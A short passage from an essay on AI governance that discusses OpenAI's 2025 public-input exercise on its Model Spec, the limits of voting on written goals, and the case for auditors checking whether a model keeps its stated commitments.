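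OpenAI took a different approach in 2025, asking more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible replies to contested requests and then comparing their preferences with the Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. In both cases the company chose the questions and decided which results to use, and it could have ignored them all.

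This is closer to contesting a goal than anything else users can do, because the participants consider how an assistant should behave in general. They also need no technical knowledge to form a view on, for example, whether an assistant should explain CPR or merely tell the caller to wait for an ambulance. Neumann and colleagues, who also call for participatory approaches, found that people's wishes differ by topic, so a vote on a whole document would hide much disagreement.

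But participants can vote only on written goals. They could not have objected to the goblins, because no draft proposed them. The traveller does not object to the commitment about revenue in OpenAI's document, but she wants to know whether the model follows it. An auditor with access to the booking records could help her more with that than a thousand voters could.
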